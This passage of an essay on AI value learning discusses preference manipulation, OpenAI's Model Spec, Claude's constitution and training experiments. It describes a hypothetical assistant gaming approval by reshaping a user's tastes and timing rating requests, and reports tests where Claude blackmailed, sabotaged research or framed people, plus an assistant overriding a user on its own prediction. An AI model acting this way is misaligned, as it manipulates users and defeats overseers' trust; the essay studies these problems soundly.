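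The preferences people report depend partly on how they are asked. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the two figures carry the same information. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People often like something more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. So an assistant that keeps asking its user to choose will partly create the preferences it records.

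An AI that gets reward for approval could learn to change people's tastes without anyone intending it to. Suppose a woman rates a good essay at 6 and a short video at 5, and an assistant sends her one item a week. If it sends essays, it collects 312 points in a year. If it sends videos, and she likes them half a point more each week until they reach 9, it collects 450. By her original taste, the year of videos is worth only 260. The assistant scores best by making her easier to please, and anyone checking her ratings would think she was satisfied throughout.

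The numbers are invented, and real tastes don't change so neatly. Kanwal and Tran mention casual listeners whom YouTube's recommendations turned into obsessive fans, and people who have become dependent on AI companions. They also cite an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole group. The experiment shows that a machine can change how people behave towards each other, but is weaker evidence that their values changed.

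Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which designers monitor how people's preferences develop and keep the AI's influence on them within limits. Any resulting changes in preferences should, among other things, be free of manipulation and have the person's reflective endorsement. It would be hopeless to demand that an AI have no influence at all. Parents and schools shape what children want on purpose, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

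That seems to be the right question to ask about the woman and her videos, but it makes the learned-value method depend on endorsement, which an AI can also influence. After a year of videos, she might sincerely say she is glad she gave up essays, but her answer would be no more reassuring than the one from the woman who became an egoist by reading a novel. A cautious designer could record what she thinks of such a change before it happens, or compare her with similar people whom the assistant had left alone.

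### Asking people what they endorse

A value learner that targets endorsement needs people's considered statements, their reasons for them, and evidence of how stable those statements are. The choice-blindness experiments show why one questionnaire is not enough. An interviewer could ask for reasons, return a month later, and present the arguments to different people in different orders. An answer that stays the same is a safer guide than one that depends on which argument came first. The interviewer would have to ask neutrally, because people become more attached to a position when they argue for it.

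Another question is what the AI may do with the answers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should help people flourish but recognizes that this could easily become paternalism. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to hold them to their higher-order goals, from a system that imposes its designers' idea of a good life. A smoker who asks an assistant to help them quit has consented to guidance. On this view, an assistant that hid cigarette shops on the map on its own initiative would be imposing something, even if the smoker would have agreed to it.

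OpenAI made a similar distinction when it revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised document is organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

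In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns equally against a model that only follows instructions literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might react to information they lack or to a chance to think again. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This rules out acting on anything like coherent extrapolated volition for an individual user, however good the extrapolation is.

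Assumptions about what a person values also have to be visible to that person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for help comparing job offers. The model may use the person's earlier remark that they like predictable hours, as long as it shows that it is doing so and lets them correct the assumption. If a system instead learned a weight for predictable hours without showing it, the person would have no visible assumption to correct.

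Conflicts between a person's own instructions are more contentious. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake, the model should check with them first. If they ask for one "even though I told you not to", it should place the order, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making the override slow and inconvenient. That seems right for anyone who gave the first instruction because they didn't trust their own self-control.

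### Training a model on principles

Designers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec, which he sees as a set of rules for action. The revised Model Spec dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. A constitution like Claude's is mainly an attempt to give an AI good motives, while the Model Spec's passages on user intent are closer to value learning.

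Kutasov and colleagues tested how well training on principles works. Their main measure was how often Claude took a harmful action, averaged over three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time before further training. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations helped surprisingly little. The results were much better when they generated new examples with an extra prompt instruction that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values more often, then removed that instruction before training.

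| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and Claude only talks it through. Training on them matched the result of the largest set with less than a twentieth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. Training on the temptations themselves can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

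In the last step of making the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to recite the constitution without internalising it.

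They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The figures support this, but the more successful examples may also have been better written in other ways. The "reasoning" in these examples is the explanation Claude gives the user. Training on good explanations made Claude behave better, but that doesn't establish that it acted *because of* the reasons it gave. Checking this is becoming harder, because Claude is getting better at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

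In the same December update, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May experiments, which found large differences between training methods, some of which generalized well. But those experiments used older models and a handful of tests, so Lindsey's remark is probably the better guide to what developers should expect from a new attempt. Similarly, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

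All of this concerns whether training can instil a set of principles, and none of it tests whether those principles are ours. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) likewise measures how well models follow OpenAI's document, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with OpenAI. If the people in Huckleberry Finn's home town had written Claude's constitution, the same methods might have cut the rate at which Claude helped runaway slaves from 22% to 3%. To show that a constitution expresses what people value, its writers would have to find out what people endorse, and then choose between their views where they disagree.

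### Ordering cigarettes

| Target | Data needed | An AI that learns what people value | An AI given human-like motives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | Recordings of reward and value signals, or a map of the circuits | A reward function inferred from a person's brain | Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward in the AI's own reward function | Supplies reward that people reject; forces bliss on them; cares about the wrong beings; behaves well only while others can punish it |
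| Learned values | Text, choices, ratings, brain activity | A model that predicts what people will choose or approve | A model that imitates people | Copies mistakes and habits; confuses means with ends; changes the preferences it measures |
| Endorsed values | Considered statements, reasons, instructions about one's future conduct | A procedure for asking people and checking their answers | A model trained on written principles and the reasons for them | Relies on shallow answers; replaces people's decisions with predictions; learns principles only in narrow contexts, or learns someone else's |

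Suppose that in March the smoker tells an AI assistant not to let them buy cigarettes. On a Friday night in June, they ask it to order a packet.

If the assistant serves the smoker's innate reward, it places the order, and it may suggest something that delivers nicotine faster. The instruction from March matters only if breaking it would bring the smoker enough negative reward to outweigh the reward from nicotine. An assistant with social drives of its own might act differently. Sympathy Reward would push it to end the craving, while Approval Reward would push it to do what the smoker would thank it for in the morning. The outcome would depend on the strengths of the two drives, which nobody yet knows how to set.

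An assistant that has learned from a smoker's past orders buys the usual brand. If it learns from ratings instead, and the smoker gives a delivery five stars at midnight but one star at breakfast, it may start asking for ratings at midnight. Asking the smoker "One packet or two?" will also probably lead to a different order than asking "Cigarettes or nicotine gum?", and hearing either question every Friday for six months may change the smoker's habits.

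An assistant that serves endorsed values has to decide which endorsement counts. If OpenAI's rule about sweets also covers cigarettes, an assistant following it would remind the smoker of what they said in March and ask whether they have changed their mind. If the smoker told it to go ahead anyway, it would place the order. An assistant that acted on its own prediction of what the smoker would ideally judge would refuse. It would probably be right about the cigarettes, but the same policy would let it overrule people on questions where different idealized versions of them would disagree.

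The smoker might do better with the stronger commitment that Mowshowitz wants. In March, they could have told the assistant to wait a day before accepting any change to the rule. A smoker with a craving can dismiss a reminder in one sentence, but the craving will often have passed by Saturday night. If the smoker still wants the cigarettes then, the assistant can order them, and the smoker will have gone one evening without them.
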